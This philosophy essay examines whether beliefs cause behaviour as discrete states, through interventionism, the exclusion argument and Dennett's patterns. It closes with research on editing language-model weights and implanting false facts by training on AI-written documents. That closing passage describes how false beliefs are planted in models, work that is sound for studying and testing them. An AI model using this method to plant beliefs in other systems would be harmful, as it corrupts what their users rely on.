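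Suppose someone judges the distance of a car in fog. Her eyes suggest 10 metres, her past experience leads her to expect 6, and her visual system treats the two as equally reliable, so she sees the car as 8 metres away. This model also implies that she would have seen the car at 11 metres if an intervention had raised her expectation to 12. It explains her judgment without specifying which neurons encode the expectation or whether they encode anything else.

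To test the model, an experimenter would have to change her expectation without changing the visual evidence. Telling her something might not be enough, since people who know that two lines in a visual illusion are equal still see one as longer. The experimenter may need to show her many cars at new distances instead. This example is easier than Clouseau's because the expectation and the evidence both contribute to every judgment, so nobody has to ask which of them had no effect.

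### How specific a cause should be

When John set off for the refrigerator, he believed there was beer in it and was in some brain state, B. Raatikainen argues that the belief caused his trip and B did not, although B seems to be a cause too. Slightly different brain states could all amount to the same belief. If John had not been in B, he would most likely have been in another of these states and gone to the refrigerator anyway. Without the belief, he would have gone to the grocery. His trip therefore depended on the belief and not on B. Peter Menzies independently arrived at essentially the same argument.

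This argument relies on what philosophers call proportionality, the idea that a cause should be neither more nor less specific than its effect requires. *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* discusses Yablo's proportionality constraint. In the standard example, also Yablo's, a pigeon pecks at anything red, and someone shows it a scarlet triangle. "It pecked because the triangle was scarlet" is too specific, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one. "It pecked because the triangle was coloured" is not specific enough, since the pigeon would have ignored a blue one.

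Woodward and Menzies both find proportionality important but disagree about what it shows. Menzies and his co-author Christian List hold that when a psychological cause is proportionate to its effect, the brain state often isn't a cause at all. Woodward allows both to be causes. On his definition, the brain state B is a cause if some intervention on it would change where John goes. One would, since an experimenter could in principle put John's brain into a state in which he believes that the beer is gone. In *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument*, Woodward (2014) traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about counterfactuals. Raatikainen considers the situation most like the actual one in which John is not in B, while Woodward considers all the ways of changing B and requires only that one of them change where John goes.

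Woodward's position is easier to accept. Neuroscientists change behaviour by changing brains, and it would be strange to deny that they had found a cause. But Woodward still needs to explain why it is often better to cite the belief. For this he uses a condition called conditional irrelevance, which Rellihan (2024) describes in *Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation*. Once we know the value of the higher-level variable, further details about the lower level must make no difference to the effect. For instance, if we know the temperature of a gas in a sealed container, we learn nothing more about its pressure from the speeds of individual molecules.

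Whether a belief meets this condition depends on what we compare it with. In the four-weight memory, the train cue switches on the lie unit if the network has stored the train fact, whatever the individual weights are, and the unit stays off if an experimenter has erased the fact. But many other sets of weights also fail to store the fact, and some of them reply to the train cue with (1, 2) instead of (1, 3). That reply is wrong, but it adds up to 3, which is enough to switch on the unit. The belief therefore meets the condition if we compare it with erasure, but not if we compare it with every way of not storing the fact.

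The same is true of John. Without his belief, he might think the beer is gone, or be unsure and go to the refrigerator to check. Raatikainen is right to recommend stating the contrast: John went to the refrigerator rather than the grocery because he believed the nearest beer was in the refrigerator rather than at the grocery.

### The exclusion objection

Woodward's definition seems to face a problem whenever a belief depends on the brain without being identical to a particular kind of brain state. In *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, Baumgartner gives the example of Shamus, who believes that speculative assets promise high profits and reaches for the phone to call his banker. Someone tells him that a credit crunch has made such assets unprofitable, and his arm relaxes. Telling him this seems not to count as an intervention on his belief, because it also changed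 the state of his brain, which is another cause of what his arm does.

Philosophers say that beliefs supervene on physical states if beliefs cannot change without some physical change. The four-weight memory again gives a simple illustration. Nobody can erase the train fact while leaving all four weights as they are, although many different sets of weights would store it. Given supervenience, Baumgartner's argument runs as follows:

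1. Any change in Shamus's belief involves a change in his brain state.
2. The brain state causes his arm to move. The route from the brain state to the arm does not go through the belief, because the brain state does not cause the belief but is what the belief depends on.
3. An intervention on the belief must be independent of all causes of the movement that are not on a route through the belief, and so it must be independent of the brain state.
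4. By the first step, no change to the belief is independent of the brain state, so no intervention on the belief is possible.
5. A cause must be something on which an intervention is possible, so the belief does not cause the movement.

A change is fat-handed if it alters other possible causes of an outcome along with its target. If Baumgartner is right, every attempt to change a belief is fat-handed, including every conversation and every psychological experiment. His argument also rests on weaker premises than earlier arguments of this kind, such as Jaegwon Kim's. He does not assume that the brain state is sufficient for the movement, or that effects rarely have two sufficient causes.

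Baumgartner argues against the claim that Woodward's theory, as stated in 2003, shows how beliefs can have physical effects without being identical to physical states. He does not conclude that beliefs have no effects. He thinks science should settle whether they do, and that a theory of causation that rules it out in advance is probably mistaken.

A causal model containing only the belief and the movement, with the brain state left out, can't establish that the belief causes the movement, even though Woodward defines causes relative to a set of variables. As Baumgartner shows in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, the conditions on an intervention apply to all causes of the effect, whether or not they are in the model. If we relaxed them to cover only the causes in the model, we could leave out the air pressure and conclude that the barometer causes the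 storm.

### Woodward's reply and its cost

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, answers that the objection is mistaken about what to control for. Total cholesterol, on a simplified definition, is the sum of high-density and low-density cholesterol. If someone has 50 units of one and 100 of the other, nobody can raise the total from 150 to 170 without changing at least one of the parts. This is true by addition, and it would be absurd to cite it as evidence that total cholesterol has no effect on the heart. Similarly, researchers testing a drug do not try to hold its chemistry fixed while varying whether patients receive it.

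Woodward expects us to hold other variables fixed only when we can set each one independently of the rest, a condition he calls independent fixability. A belief and the brain state it depends on do not meet this condition. He revises his definitions so that an intervention on a belief may also change that brain state, and so that we need not hold the brain state fixed. Under the revised definitions, telling Shamus about the credit crunch can count as an intervention on his belief.

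Total cholesterol can be changed in well-defined ways and still have no single effect on heart disease. Low-density cholesterol promotes the disease and high-density cholesterol helps prevent it, so raising the total by 20 units may do harm or good depending on which part rises. Similarly, a belief would have no single effect if different changes to the brain that each removed it led to different behaviour. Woodward's exemption allows beliefs to be causes, but experiments have to show whether a given belief has a consistent effect.

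Baumgartner objects that, under the revised theory, interventions can no longer decide between two hypotheses. On one, Shamus's belief and his brain state both cause the movement. On the other, only the brain state does, and the belief merely accompanies it. Since every permitted intervention on the belief also changes the brain state, both hypotheses predict the same result in every experiment. Under the revised definition, the belief is a cause anyway. Woodward had summed up his theory with the slogan that there is no causal difference without a difference in what we can manipulate. Baumgartner argues that anyone who accepts the revision and still holds that beliefs are distinct from brain states must give up that slogan.

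Eronen agrees that once we know the full causal structure, no further experiment could show that the belief is a cause. But he points out that finding this structure takes a great deal of research, and that the results could count against beliefs being causes. A belief depends on many physical variables. Changing any one of them might affect behaviour only under special conditions, while changing the belief affects behaviour in a stable way across many conditions. If no such stable relation existed, there would be no reason to include beliefs in the model.

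This answer is reasonable for anyone who wants to know what to change to change what people do. It will not satisfy someone who thinks a cause must add something of its own to what the brain already does. But there is good reason to reject that requirement, because it would also rule out the drug, the editorial policy and the North Atlantic Oscillation as causes.

When beliefs share storage, Woodward's exemption has to be read narrowly. It allows a change to be fat-handed about weights or neurons, but not to damage other beliefs. Subtracting the train fact from the four-weight memory leaves the hotel fact intact, so this can count as an intervention on the train fact. Setting all the weights to zero also erases the train fact, and it changes only weights that the train fact depends on. But it erases the hotel fact too, which is a separate possible cause of the conclusion and not part of the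 train fact's physical basis.

### Beliefs defined by their effects

Rellihan argues that even the revised theory fits poorly with role functionalism, a popular view of what mental states are. On this view, to be in pain is to be in some state or other that plays a certain causal role. Damage to the body typically produces the state, and the state typically produces wincing and avoidance. On a similar account of Clouseau's belief, he is in some state that reading timetables typically produces and that typically leads him to doubt people who say they came by the morning train.

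Rellihan distinguishes the state that plays the role from everything needed for it to play that role. For pain, the state might be the firing of certain nerve fibres, which is distinct enough from avoidance to cause it. But functionalists hold that being in pain also requires the firing to be connected to avoidance and to pain's other typical effects. If so, pain is not distinct enough from those effects to pass the test of independent fixability.

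According to Rellihan, functional properties fail conditional irrelevance too. Suppose surgery cuts the connection between Clouseau's state and another of its typical effects, such as telling travellers to take the bus. On a strict definition, the state no longer plays the whole role, so he no longer has the belief. But he would still catch the butler's lie, because that connection is intact. Knowing that he lacks the belief therefore does not tell us whether he will catch the lie, which depends on further details about his brain. A functionalist could require only most of the role, but some cases near the boundary would raise the same problem. Rellihan notes that other higher-level properties, such as temperature and being red, seem to pass both tests.

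Beebee (2017), in *Epiphenomenalism for Functionalists*, raises a related worry that does not depend on Woodward's tests. She invents the property of being a letter-maker. Something is a letter-maker when it is in a state that her presence at the computer typically helps to cause and that typically makes a letter appear on her screen. Her pet Fang has this property while standing on the "k" key. If Fang had not been a letter-maker, no "k" would have appeared. But it seems wrong to list being a letter-maker as a further cause alongside Fang's paw on the key, because that would count the same cause twice. Beebee thinks the same problem arises for functional properties such as being in pain.

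Beebee's problem arises because the definition of a functional property already mentions its effects. The exclusion problem arises instead because a belief depends on the brain, and she is fairly confident that Woodward or someone like him has solved it. She does not find her own result alarming, because pains can still be events that cause other events, and knowing that someone is in pain is still useful, even if being in pain is not the property that does the causing.

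Both arguments are strong against someone who defines a belief by the effect it is supposed to explain. But we can often identify a belief in another way. In the four-weight memory, the network counts as having stored the train fact because of how it replies to the train cue, and the lie unit plays no part in that reply. An experimenter could store the fact and disconnect the lie unit, or erase the fact and switch on the lie unit by hand. The stored fact and the conclusion can therefore be fixed independently of each other, and the fact can cause the conclusion.

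On Dennett's view, Jim believes there is coffee in the kitchen because this belief belongs to the best overall interpretation of his behaviour. This makes Eronen's account more open to the objection that a belief isn't distinct enough from an action to cause it. Eronen denies that beliefs are just patterns of behaviour, partly so that they can cause behaviour. He could add that the best interpretation draws on many actions, so Jim might still have the belief even if he didn't go to the kitchen on one occasion. A belief explains an action better when its existence depends less on that action.

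### Whether it was the train or the hotel

The account so far supports the claim that beliefs matter to behaviour, but it gives too many causes when applied directly to Clouseau. If we fix the hotel belief as absent, adding or removing the train belief changes whether he catches the lie, so the train belief is a direct cause. If we fix the train belief as absent, the hotel belief is a direct cause by the same reasoning. Woodward's definition allows both because it requires only that we can hold the other variables fixed at some value, which need not be their actual value. The result shows only that either belief can lead Clouseau to his conclusion, which anyone who accepts that beliefs are causes already grants.

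Proportionality does not help to choose between the two beliefs. If Clouseau would have reached his conclusion with either belief alone, he needed only to have at least one of them, so "he believed something that ruled out the butler's story" fits the effect better than "he believed that the train was out of service". The stricter view that Raatikainen and Menzies share fails in the same way as the but-for test, because it counts neither belief as a cause, while Woodward's definition counts both, whichever one he actually used.

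Interventionists have a separate account of what caused what on a particular occasion, which handles pre-emption by combining interventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one group of genes produces a trait, and a second group would become active and produce the same trait if the first were switched off. A geneticist can keep the second group inactive, vary the first, and see whether the trait changes.

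The geneticist can do this because a gene can be present without being active, and there are ways to control its activity. To do the same with Clouseau, we would have to keep the hotel belief idle without removing it. Talking about trains beforehand, or distracting him whenever hotels come up, would be closer to this than telling him that the hotel is open, which changes what he believes rather than which of his beliefs he uses. These changes would also have to meet Woodward's conditions, and a distraction that stopped him from thinking about the hotel might fail them by also stopping him from thinking about the butler.

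On Woodward's account, we can say that Clouseau acted on the train belief and not on the hotel belief if the model has a variable for the use of each, as the earlier model did, and if it is possible to intervene on these variables separately. His theory does not guarantee that such variables exist. On Eronen's view, they would be as real as other psychological states if several independent methods revealed them. For example, we might look at what Clouseau had been talking about, what he gives as his reason, and whether he withdraws the accusation when he learns that the train was running. Any one of these could mislead, but if they regularly agreed, they would be good evidence about which belief he used, even if nobody could find either belief in his head.

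## Views on which belief explanations need no discrete state

The first premise of the eliminativist argument is that ordinary people who explain behaviour by beliefs are committed to those beliefs being functionally discrete. If they have no such commitment, or have it only in a weak form, then shared weights cannot show that nobody has beliefs. Philosophers who argue this way disagree about what belief explanations claim, and so they disagree about Clouseau, who had two beliefs that each implied the butler was lying.

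### Inner causes without a blueprint

Egan rejects the least. She accepts something like propositional modularity, including the claim that beliefs are inner causes of behaviour, but denies that ordinary people have any view about what in the head makes this possible. On her position, which she calls minimalism, commonsense psychology consists of generalizations. One is that someone who wants something and believes that a certain action is the only way to get it will, other things being equal, take that action. This describes a belief by its typical causes and effects, and it could be true of a creature with sentences in its head, a distributed network or an immaterial soul.

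Some philosophers hold that belief explanations only show an action to be reasonable and do not name its cause. Egan thinks this misdescribes how people explain actions. When we say that a woman gave up smoking because she thought it was harming her, "because" seems to mean the same as in "the house burned down because the wiring was overloaded". She also cites attribution theory, the branch of social psychology that studies how people explain behaviour. Its researchers say that people treat beliefs, fears and character traits as causes, for instance when they attribute an athlete's efforts partly to her belief that she is the best in her sport.

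Egan's evidence that people have no view about the machinery comes from children. Children have the concepts of belief, desire and intention by the age of six or seven and use them well. She finds no evidence that they have also come to believe that a cause inside the head must be a separate part. That seems right, but a practice can presuppose something its users have never considered. A child who counts her change relies on coins not merging in her pocket, though she has never thought about it. So what children believe about brains doesn't settle what belief explanations require.

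Egan uses minimalism against another eliminativist argument, from Martin Davies. Anyone with the concept of a bachelor can infer that Oscar is unmarried from the fact that he is a bachelor, and can do the same for Elmer. Davies argued that we ordinarily explain both inferences by a single ability, and that this explanation requires a single inner state causally involved in both. Distributed networks typically have no such state. In Smolensky's example, a network's pattern for coffee in a cup differs from its pattern for coffee in a jar, and the two have only a family resemblance. Egan accepts that there is a single ability but denies that common sense includes any view of how it works. By the same reasoning, Clouseau could use his belief about the train on two occasions without his brain doing exactly the same thing each time.

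Minimalism still excludes some cases. Like Clark, Egan rules out a robot that Martians steer from far away, because no beliefs of its own cause its behaviour. She thinks courts apply a similar standard when they decline to convict someone who killed under a hypnotist's control. So behaving as if one acted on a belief is not enough. If we apply this standard to single beliefs, Clouseau reasoned from his belief about the hotel only if something inside him, and not just his behaviour, makes that true.

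Egan does not say what that something is. Her comparison with the sickle-cell gene does not cover backups, such as genes that would take over if others were switched off. Geneticists can tell which genes were at work by checking which ones the cell has copied into RNA, an event distinct from having the gene. If active beliefs correspond to the current activity of hidden units, as she suggests, that activity is where to look for a similar event in a network. She would still have to explain which activity counts as using which belief.

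### A practice with no theory of the mind

In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Bogdan describes commonsense psychology as a practice, possibly innate, of gathering, using and sharing information about other people, not as a theory of the mind. He allows that something in the head must implement beliefs, as exchanges of paper implement payments, but no discovery about networks could refute so weak a claim. Eliminativists therefore need to attribute a stronger claim about mental machinery to ordinary people, and Bogdan argues that ordinary people make no such claim.

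According to Bogdan, we can properly say that David believes the sand is hot whether he is an adult, a small child or a chimpanzee, and whether or not he has ever put the thought into words. It is hard to see how one sentence could describe the inner workings of such different minds. Similarly, we can say that a woman saw the boat, which is an object, or that she saw that the boat was approaching, which is a fact, but nobody supposes that she has separate visual systems for objects and facts.

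These are good reasons not to read the grammar of belief sentences into the brain. Bogdan argues mostly against the idea that thoughts have parts arranged like the words of a sentence, because he thinks eliminativists must assume this to explain how beliefs have effects. But Ramsey and colleagues need to assume only that one belief can be active while another is idle. Bogdan thinks his conclusions also apply to this weaker assumption, but his examples do little to support that. Whatever David's brain is like, we can still ask whether he stayed off the beach because the sand was hot or because he had a book to finish.

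Bogdan comes closest to answering when he suggests that the roles people give to beliefs may not be meant to trace actual causal paths in the mind. When we predict that David will avoid the hot sand, we may just be extrapolating from our own experience. The prediction works only if something in David connects his representations with his actions, but that connection need not have the form our explanation suggests. On this view, "he reasoned from the train" would be a good explanation of Clouseau if it helped others anticipate what he would do, such as apologise when he learns that the train was running. If "he reasoned from the hotel" helped them equally well, there would be no further question about which explanation was correct.

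But people also ask about reasons when there is nothing left to predict. For example, a woman who wonders whether her late father moved to the coast to be near her or to sail wants to know what motivated him.

Following Jerry Fodor, Bogdan also holds that cognitive scientists understand vision and grammar much better than they understand general thinking, which is where commonsense psychology does well. He infers that commonsense psychology succeeds because it deals with what people do with representations and leaves out how the mind produces them. Its success would be surprising if it depended on a detailed theory of mental machinery, but the assumption that beliefs can act one at a time is not very detailed, and people could share it while knowing nothing else about how the mind works.

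### Beliefs as patterns

Daniel Dennett's *Two Contrasts* (1991), a direct reply to Ramsey and colleagues, distinguishes folk psychology as a craft from folk psychology as a science, while agreeing that any part of it is open to revision. *Dennett's Response to Eliminativism*, a set of lecture notes on that paper, illustrates the difference with everyday physics. People jump back when spilled water runs towards the edge of a table, but stay where they are if the table has a raised lip. They do this quickly and well, though they are often wrong about siphons. Any theory of liquids they have may be false, but their reactions still mostly keep them dry.

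Dennett proposed that we predict people by relying on a pattern. Since *Intentional Systems* (1971), he had been interested in anything whose behaviour we can predict by treating it as rational. As Stich explains in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), this includes some computers, whether or not they could be conscious.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, compares beliefs with centres of gravity. A naval architect has to take account of a ship's centre of gravity to keep it from capsizing, even though it isn't a part anyone could find inside the ship. On Dennett's account, a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list. He illustrates this with rows of ninety dots in alternating blocks of ten black and ten white, to which he adds random errors. If there are few errors, we can describe a row by giving the rule and listing the exceptions.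 Once there are so many that no description is shorter than a complete list, the row no longer has a pattern. Ascribing a belief to someone likewise replaces a long list of movements with a short description that still predicts most of what they do.

Dennett accepts that two observers could find different patterns in the same person, ascribe different beliefs to her, and predict her about equally well while making different mistakes. He thinks there need not be a deeper fact about which observer is right. On this view, which belief Clouseau reasoned from would depend on what else he does. If he rings the railway company to check his conclusion and never mentions the hotel, the better pattern is the one in which he reasoned from his belief about the train. If everything he does fits both patterns equally well, there is no fact about which belief he reasoned from.

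This leaves out which belief the network used, as the four-weight memory shows. Suppose that in the version with a backup, chance instead of earlier conversation determines which cue the network tries first. The lie unit comes on after one recall either way, so an observer who sees only that unit can't tell which fact the network used. But the output units recalled (1, 3) if it used the train fact and (2, 1) if it used the hotel fact, and an experimenter could have recorded which. It would be strange to insist that there was no truth about which one it used. Dennett could count this inner activity as part of the data, as Eronen's causal reading of him would permit. Which belief explains the lie would then depend on events inside the system, though still not on separate storage.

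### Program explanation

Egan lists Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit among the philosophers who had defended views like hers. Jackson and Pettit also proposed an account of how a property can explain an effect without producing it. Suppose that someone boils water in a sealed glass flask, and the flask cracks. A particular molecule struck the glass hard enough to break a bond. But the flask also cracked because the water was boiling. At that temperature, some molecule was bound to hit the glass hard enough, even if this one had missed.

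Jackson and Pettit call this a program explanation, because a computer program similarly ensures that certain things happen while the circuits produce them. On their account, a property is causally relevant to an effect if its presence ensures that some lower-level property produces the effect. Citing the temperature also gives us information that a description of the molecule leaves out, namely that the flask would have cracked even if the molecules had moved differently.

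A belief can fit this account without being stored separately. If Clouseau believes that the train is out of service, some state of his brain will, in the right circumstances, lead him to conclude that the butler lied. That state can differ between people who have the belief, and the connections that store the belief may also store many others. The account is a good answer to the question of how a belief can matter at all when it shares its storage.

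The definition as it stands counts both of Clouseau's beliefs as relevant even if he used only one. Suppose a hammer is set to fall on the flask if the glass has not cracked within an hour. The hammer ensures that something will crack the flask, but if the boiling water does so first, the hammer plays no part. In the same way, if Clouseau would otherwise have relied on his belief about the hotel, that belief ensures that some state of his brain will lead him to his conclusion, even if he actually reaches it using only the other belief.

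Jackson and Pettit could amend their account to require that the property ensure the kind of process that actually produced the effect. The boiling water ensured that a molecule would strike the glass, and that blow broke it, while the hammer ensured only that something would break it. In the four-weight memory, after talk of trains, the train fact ensured that the network would recall (1, 3), and this recall switched on the lie unit. The hotel fact ensured only that some recall would switch it on. The amended account gives the right answer, but only because recalling the train fact and recalling the hotel fact are different processes.

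### How often there is a definite answer

The table applies these views to three versions of Clouseau. In the first two, he reasons from his belief about the train and doesn't use his belief about the hotel, though it is available. In the third, he reaches his conclusion in a single step, and nothing in him corresponds to using one belief without the other.

| View | He used the train belief, and his behaviour shows it | He used the train belief, but only his inner activity shows it | No separate use of either belief |
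|---|---|---|---|
| Egan, with an account of use added | Train | Train | Both, or no answer |
| Bogdan | Train, as the more useful thing to say | Nothing to choose between them | Nothing to choose between them |
| Dennett, counting only outward behaviour | Train | No answer | No answer |
| Program explanation, as first stated | Both | Both | Both |
| Program explanation, amended | Train | Train | Depends on how finely we describe the process |

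Anyone who accepts that there may be no answer to which belief caused an action can reply that people overestimate how often there is one. Ramsey and colleagues themselves claimed only that people expect a definite answer in most cases, so common sense is compatible with some exceptions. People are also overconfident about their reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position could have influenced them.

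Nisbett and Wilson's experiment is evidence that people often explain their choices wrongly, not that there is no right explanation. They could correct the shoppers because position had measurably affected what the shoppers chose. If anything, the experiment supports the assumption that a choice has definite causes.

American employment law also distinguishes a reason that influenced a decision from one that merely would have led to the same decision. Since 1991, an employer who lets an employee's sex influence a decision has broken the law even if a legitimate reason would have produced the same result. The legitimate reason can reduce what the employee recovers, but it does not excuse the employer. Courts could not apply this rule if they could never tell the two kinds of reason apart.

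The reply is reasonable for a mind that reaches a conclusion in one step, and for cases in which two beliefs contributed inseparably. It should not extend to cases in which only one of the beliefs was in use, just because an outside observer couldn't tell. How much common sense would have to give up depends on how often each kind of case occurs. If Stich is right that people often have several beliefs that would lead them to the same conclusion, and if human minds had no separate events in which they use each belief, the exceptions would be too numerous to dismiss.

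### If common sense is wrong about beliefs

Suppose the exceptions were that numerous, and commonsense psychology were badly wrong about how beliefs cause things. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Stich and his co-authors treated whether to conclude that beliefs don't exist as a judgment call. By 1991, Stich had come to think that this inference could not be made to work. To get from "common sense makes many false claims about beliefs" to "there are no beliefs", an eliminativist needs a theory of reference, a theory of what connects a word to the things it picks out.

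Eliminativists often write as if a word in a theory refers to whatever fits all or nearly all of the theory's claims about it. On that assumption, if nothing fits what common sense claims about beliefs, there are no beliefs. Stich points out that if a few false claims were enough to make a word refer to nothing, hardly anything modern science describes would exist either, since every current theory probably contains some false claims.

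William Lycan, whom Stich quotes, took the opposite view. On the theory of reference he prefers, a word's history attaches it to a kind of thing, and the word can still refer to that kind when people are mistaken about it. He thinks "belief" "points dimly toward a natural kind" that only a mature psychology will reveal. Beliefs may turn out to have few of the properties that common sense gives them, and Lycan is willing to abandon large parts of the commonsense account without concluding that he has stopped talking about belief.

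Stich, Ramsey and Garon at first answered that Lycan's theory would save anything from elimination. It would even let us claim that phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things, exists and is really oxygen. They supposed that the correct theory of reference must lie between the two. Stich later withdrew this answer because he no longer thought there was a correct theory for such cases.

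Stich's reason comes from how philosophers test theories of reference. Suppose that the story of Jonah grew out of tall tales about a man who was never inside a fish, and that somebody else, unknown to the storytellers, really did survive three days inside one. Most people judge that "Jonah" refers to the first man, and philosophers count this in favour of theories like Lycan's. Stich infers that a theory of reference describes the unspoken assumptions behind such judgments. Those assumptions may not settle unusual cases. He suggests imagining that the claims of a theory we accept turn out, one after another, to be false. At some point, he reports, most people no longer know whether the theory's terms refer to anything. If common sense is as wrong about the mind as eliminativists think, then "there are no beliefs" may be neither true nor false.

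He admits that this is an empirical claim he lacks the data to establish. But he has a second argument that does not depend on it. The historical chains that connect "Rebecca" to his daughter, "water" to water and "quark" to quarks are quite different, and he thinks they belong together only because people happen to find them all intuitively acceptable. A slightly different set of chains would define another relation between words and things. "Belief" might refer to nothing while standing in this other relation to states that people really have. Stich sees no reason to care which of the two relations holds.

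Lycan's and the later Stich's arguments block the conclusion that nobody has beliefs, but they don't show that Clouseau acted on one belief and not another. Psychologists might eventually discover that the states Lycan thinks "belief" refers to never cause actions separately. Clouseau would then still have beliefs about the train and the hotel, but people would be wrong whenever they claimed that he had used only one. And if his brain did recall the fact about the train and not the fact about the hotel, that would be true whatever "belief" turns out to refer to.

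### Attitudes made for explaining machines

Chalmers wants to explain what AI systems do by their attitudes to propositions, but he grants that belief and desire may be too crude and that researchers may have to devise better categories as they go. He calls these generalized propositional attitudes. For example, a thermostat may not believe anything, but it can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 as its goal. The content of these attitudes need not be structured like a sentence. A mouse's map-like representation of places counts, because what it represents can be true or false. This approach also avoids some of the dispute over whether AI systems have minds, since people more readily accept that a machine has a goal or a model of the world than that it has a desire or a belief.

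An explanation that uses these attitudes no longer has to match everything that common sense assumes about belief. A researcher can define an attitude, look for it in a system and use it if it helps, without first deciding whether "belief" refers to it. But dividing up content differently does not by itself remove the question of which of two sufficient reasons led to an action. Suppose Clouseau has no separate beliefs about the hotel and the railway line, only one large inner map of the district that marks the hotel as closed and the line as out of use. We could still ask which part of the map he consulted, much as we might ask whether a driver found a village by following the river or the railway line on her map.

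The same choice arises in the "thought logging" system that Chalmers hopes to build, which would record an AI system's attitudes over time. In his simple example, the log for a chess program records a goal of winning, a judgment that a certain queen move has an 80 per cent chance of leading to a win, a new goal of making that move, and the move itself. Since a system may have infinitely many attitudes, he suggests that the log might include only the active ones. Such a log would be enough to identify the belief that led to Clouseau's conclusion if his belief about the hotel never became active. If both beliefs became active, the log would list both without showing which had led to his conclusion.

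Chalmers therefore proposes a further stage, "reason logging", which would link an earlier attitude to a later one whenever the earlier one played a substantial role in forming the later one. To draw that link from the judgment about the train and not the one about the hotel, the logging system would need a way to identify which judgment had played that role. Calling the judgments generalized attitudes does not provide one. Chalmers asks for these links only where possible, so a log could omit them for a network that reached its conclusion in a single step.

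## Whether one belief can be changed while the others stay fixed

To find out whether Clouseau reasoned from his belief about the train, an experimenter could change that belief and see whether he still catches the lie. If the change also weakens his belief about the hotel and he misses the lie, she can't tell which change made him miss it. The but-for test and Woodward's account therefore both require a way to change one belief without changing the other.

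The four-weight memory holds only two facts, and one can be changed while the other stays fixed. A language model, a network that learns to predict the next word of a text, holds a vast number of facts in shared weights. Researchers can try to change one fact and then check whether many others stay the same. If they could never change one without disturbing others, the eliminativist would have a good case that nothing in such a network amounts to losing a single belief.

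### Reasonable revision and spillover

Beliefs support one another, so someone who gives one up often has reason to give up others. W. V. Quine and J. S. Ullian described a "web" of belief in which the central beliefs are harder to overturn than those at the edge, though any of them could be given up. Holists sometimes add that a belief's content depends on its place in the web. On an extreme version of this view, any change to Clouseau's belief about the train would change what he means by "the hotel is closed", so his belief about the hotel could not stay the same. This version is too strong, because it implies that nobody ever changes their mind about a train and goes on thinking the same thing about a hotel.

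Suppose Clouseau read in a local guide that the train was not running and the hotel was closed. He thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the guide is up to date, in which case everything in it is true. If it is out of date, each entry has an even chance of being true, independently of the others. He should then be 95 per cent confident that the hotel is closed (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5). If he learns that the train was running, he knows that the guide is out of date, and his confidence about the hotel should fall to 50 per cent. If he had instead concluded that the hotel was closed because he found its doors locked, learning about the train should not change his confidence.

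The same fall to 50 per cent is thus a reasonable revision if Clouseau relied on the guide, but damage if he tried the doors. This kind of damage is spillover, a change to another belief that losing the first gave no reason for. Revision is an effect of losing the train belief, so if Clouseau then misses the lie, that loss made him miss it, partly by changing his hotel belief. Spillover changes the hotel belief by a route that bypasses the train belief, which makes the experimenter's change fat-handed. Even revision makes it harder to tell which of the two beliefs led to his conclusion, because the experimenter wants to know what he would have concluded with the hotel belief intact. She would have to hold that belief fixed by some further means.

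To tell the two apart, she needs to know which revisions were reasonable. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, propose comparing the model with an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which revises its degrees of confidence by the rules of probability. They explain that this is hard because a new fact may not determine which other beliefs to revise. A model that learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots could conclude that both are American, that both are Canadian, or that both come from somewhere else. The reasonable revision also depends on the model's other beliefs, as it did with Clouseau's guide, so an experimenter would have to find out what those are first.

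Hase and colleagues avoid this problem by studying a small case. They generated noisy sentences from facts in Wikidata, a public database, and trained a language model from scratch on those sentences. They then fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. After each edit, the Bayesian model gives the exact probability that each related statement should have.

No one can do this for a model trained on much of the internet, but an experimenter can run two rougher checks. She can use the same method to make an equally large change to an unrelated fact. If this damages the hotel belief just as much, the method is causing the damage. She can also give the unedited model the new information in conversation and see which other answers change. A change that appears only after she edits the weights is probably spillover.

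### Editing a fact in the weights

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues published a method for overwriting a single fact in a language model without retraining it. It treats the weights of one layer much like the matrix memory described earlier. The model's internal representation of a subject, such as the Space Needle in Seattle, is the cue, and the weights return information about that subject. Adding the right numbers to the weights makes the same cue return "London". AlphaEdit, a later method, chooses those numbers so that they don't change what the weights return for other cues the researchers want to protect. Adding the train fact to the four-weight memory left the hotel answer unchanged for the same reason.

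Critics doubt that such an edit changes a belief. Hase and colleagues say that, in practice, editing changes the model's output for one prompt from an old answer to a new one. In their experiments, edits carried over poorly to related statements, and the edited models' probabilities consistently differed from those of a Bayesian reasoner. This is the opposite of spillover, because the edited fact changes but things that should change with it do not.

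A change this well contained has probably altered only the model's response to a word, because a belief has to be connected to what follows from it as well as independent of unrelated beliefs. In 1983 Stich described an old woman, Mrs T, who says that President McKinley was assassinated but can't say whether McKinley is dead when someone asks. Most people hesitate to say that she still believes he was assassinated. A model that places the Space Needle in London but still recommends it to visitors to Seattle is in a similar state.

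Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found further evidence of this when they tried to implant false stories with AlphaEdit. They broke each story into single-sentence edits, and the model often adopted one aspect of the story without the rest. They suggest this happens because AlphaEdit relies on the activations at the last word of the subject, which also reflect everything earlier in the sentence. "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment, but a sentence long enough to identify it ties the new answer to that sentence's wording. Making more edits per claim didn't reliably help. The result is evidence against the idea that a belief with consequences is a single association that someone can overwrite. It doesn't show that AlphaEdit fails on simple facts, which it was designed to edit.

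### Training a model on a false fact

Slocum and colleagues had more success with further training. They implanted 24 false facts, normally one at a time, in the model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. One was that cakes bake at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F. For each fact, another AI wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the fact was true. The researchers trained the model on these and on 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they also tried AlphaEdit and, for each fact, the best of 20 persuasive prompts written by an AI.

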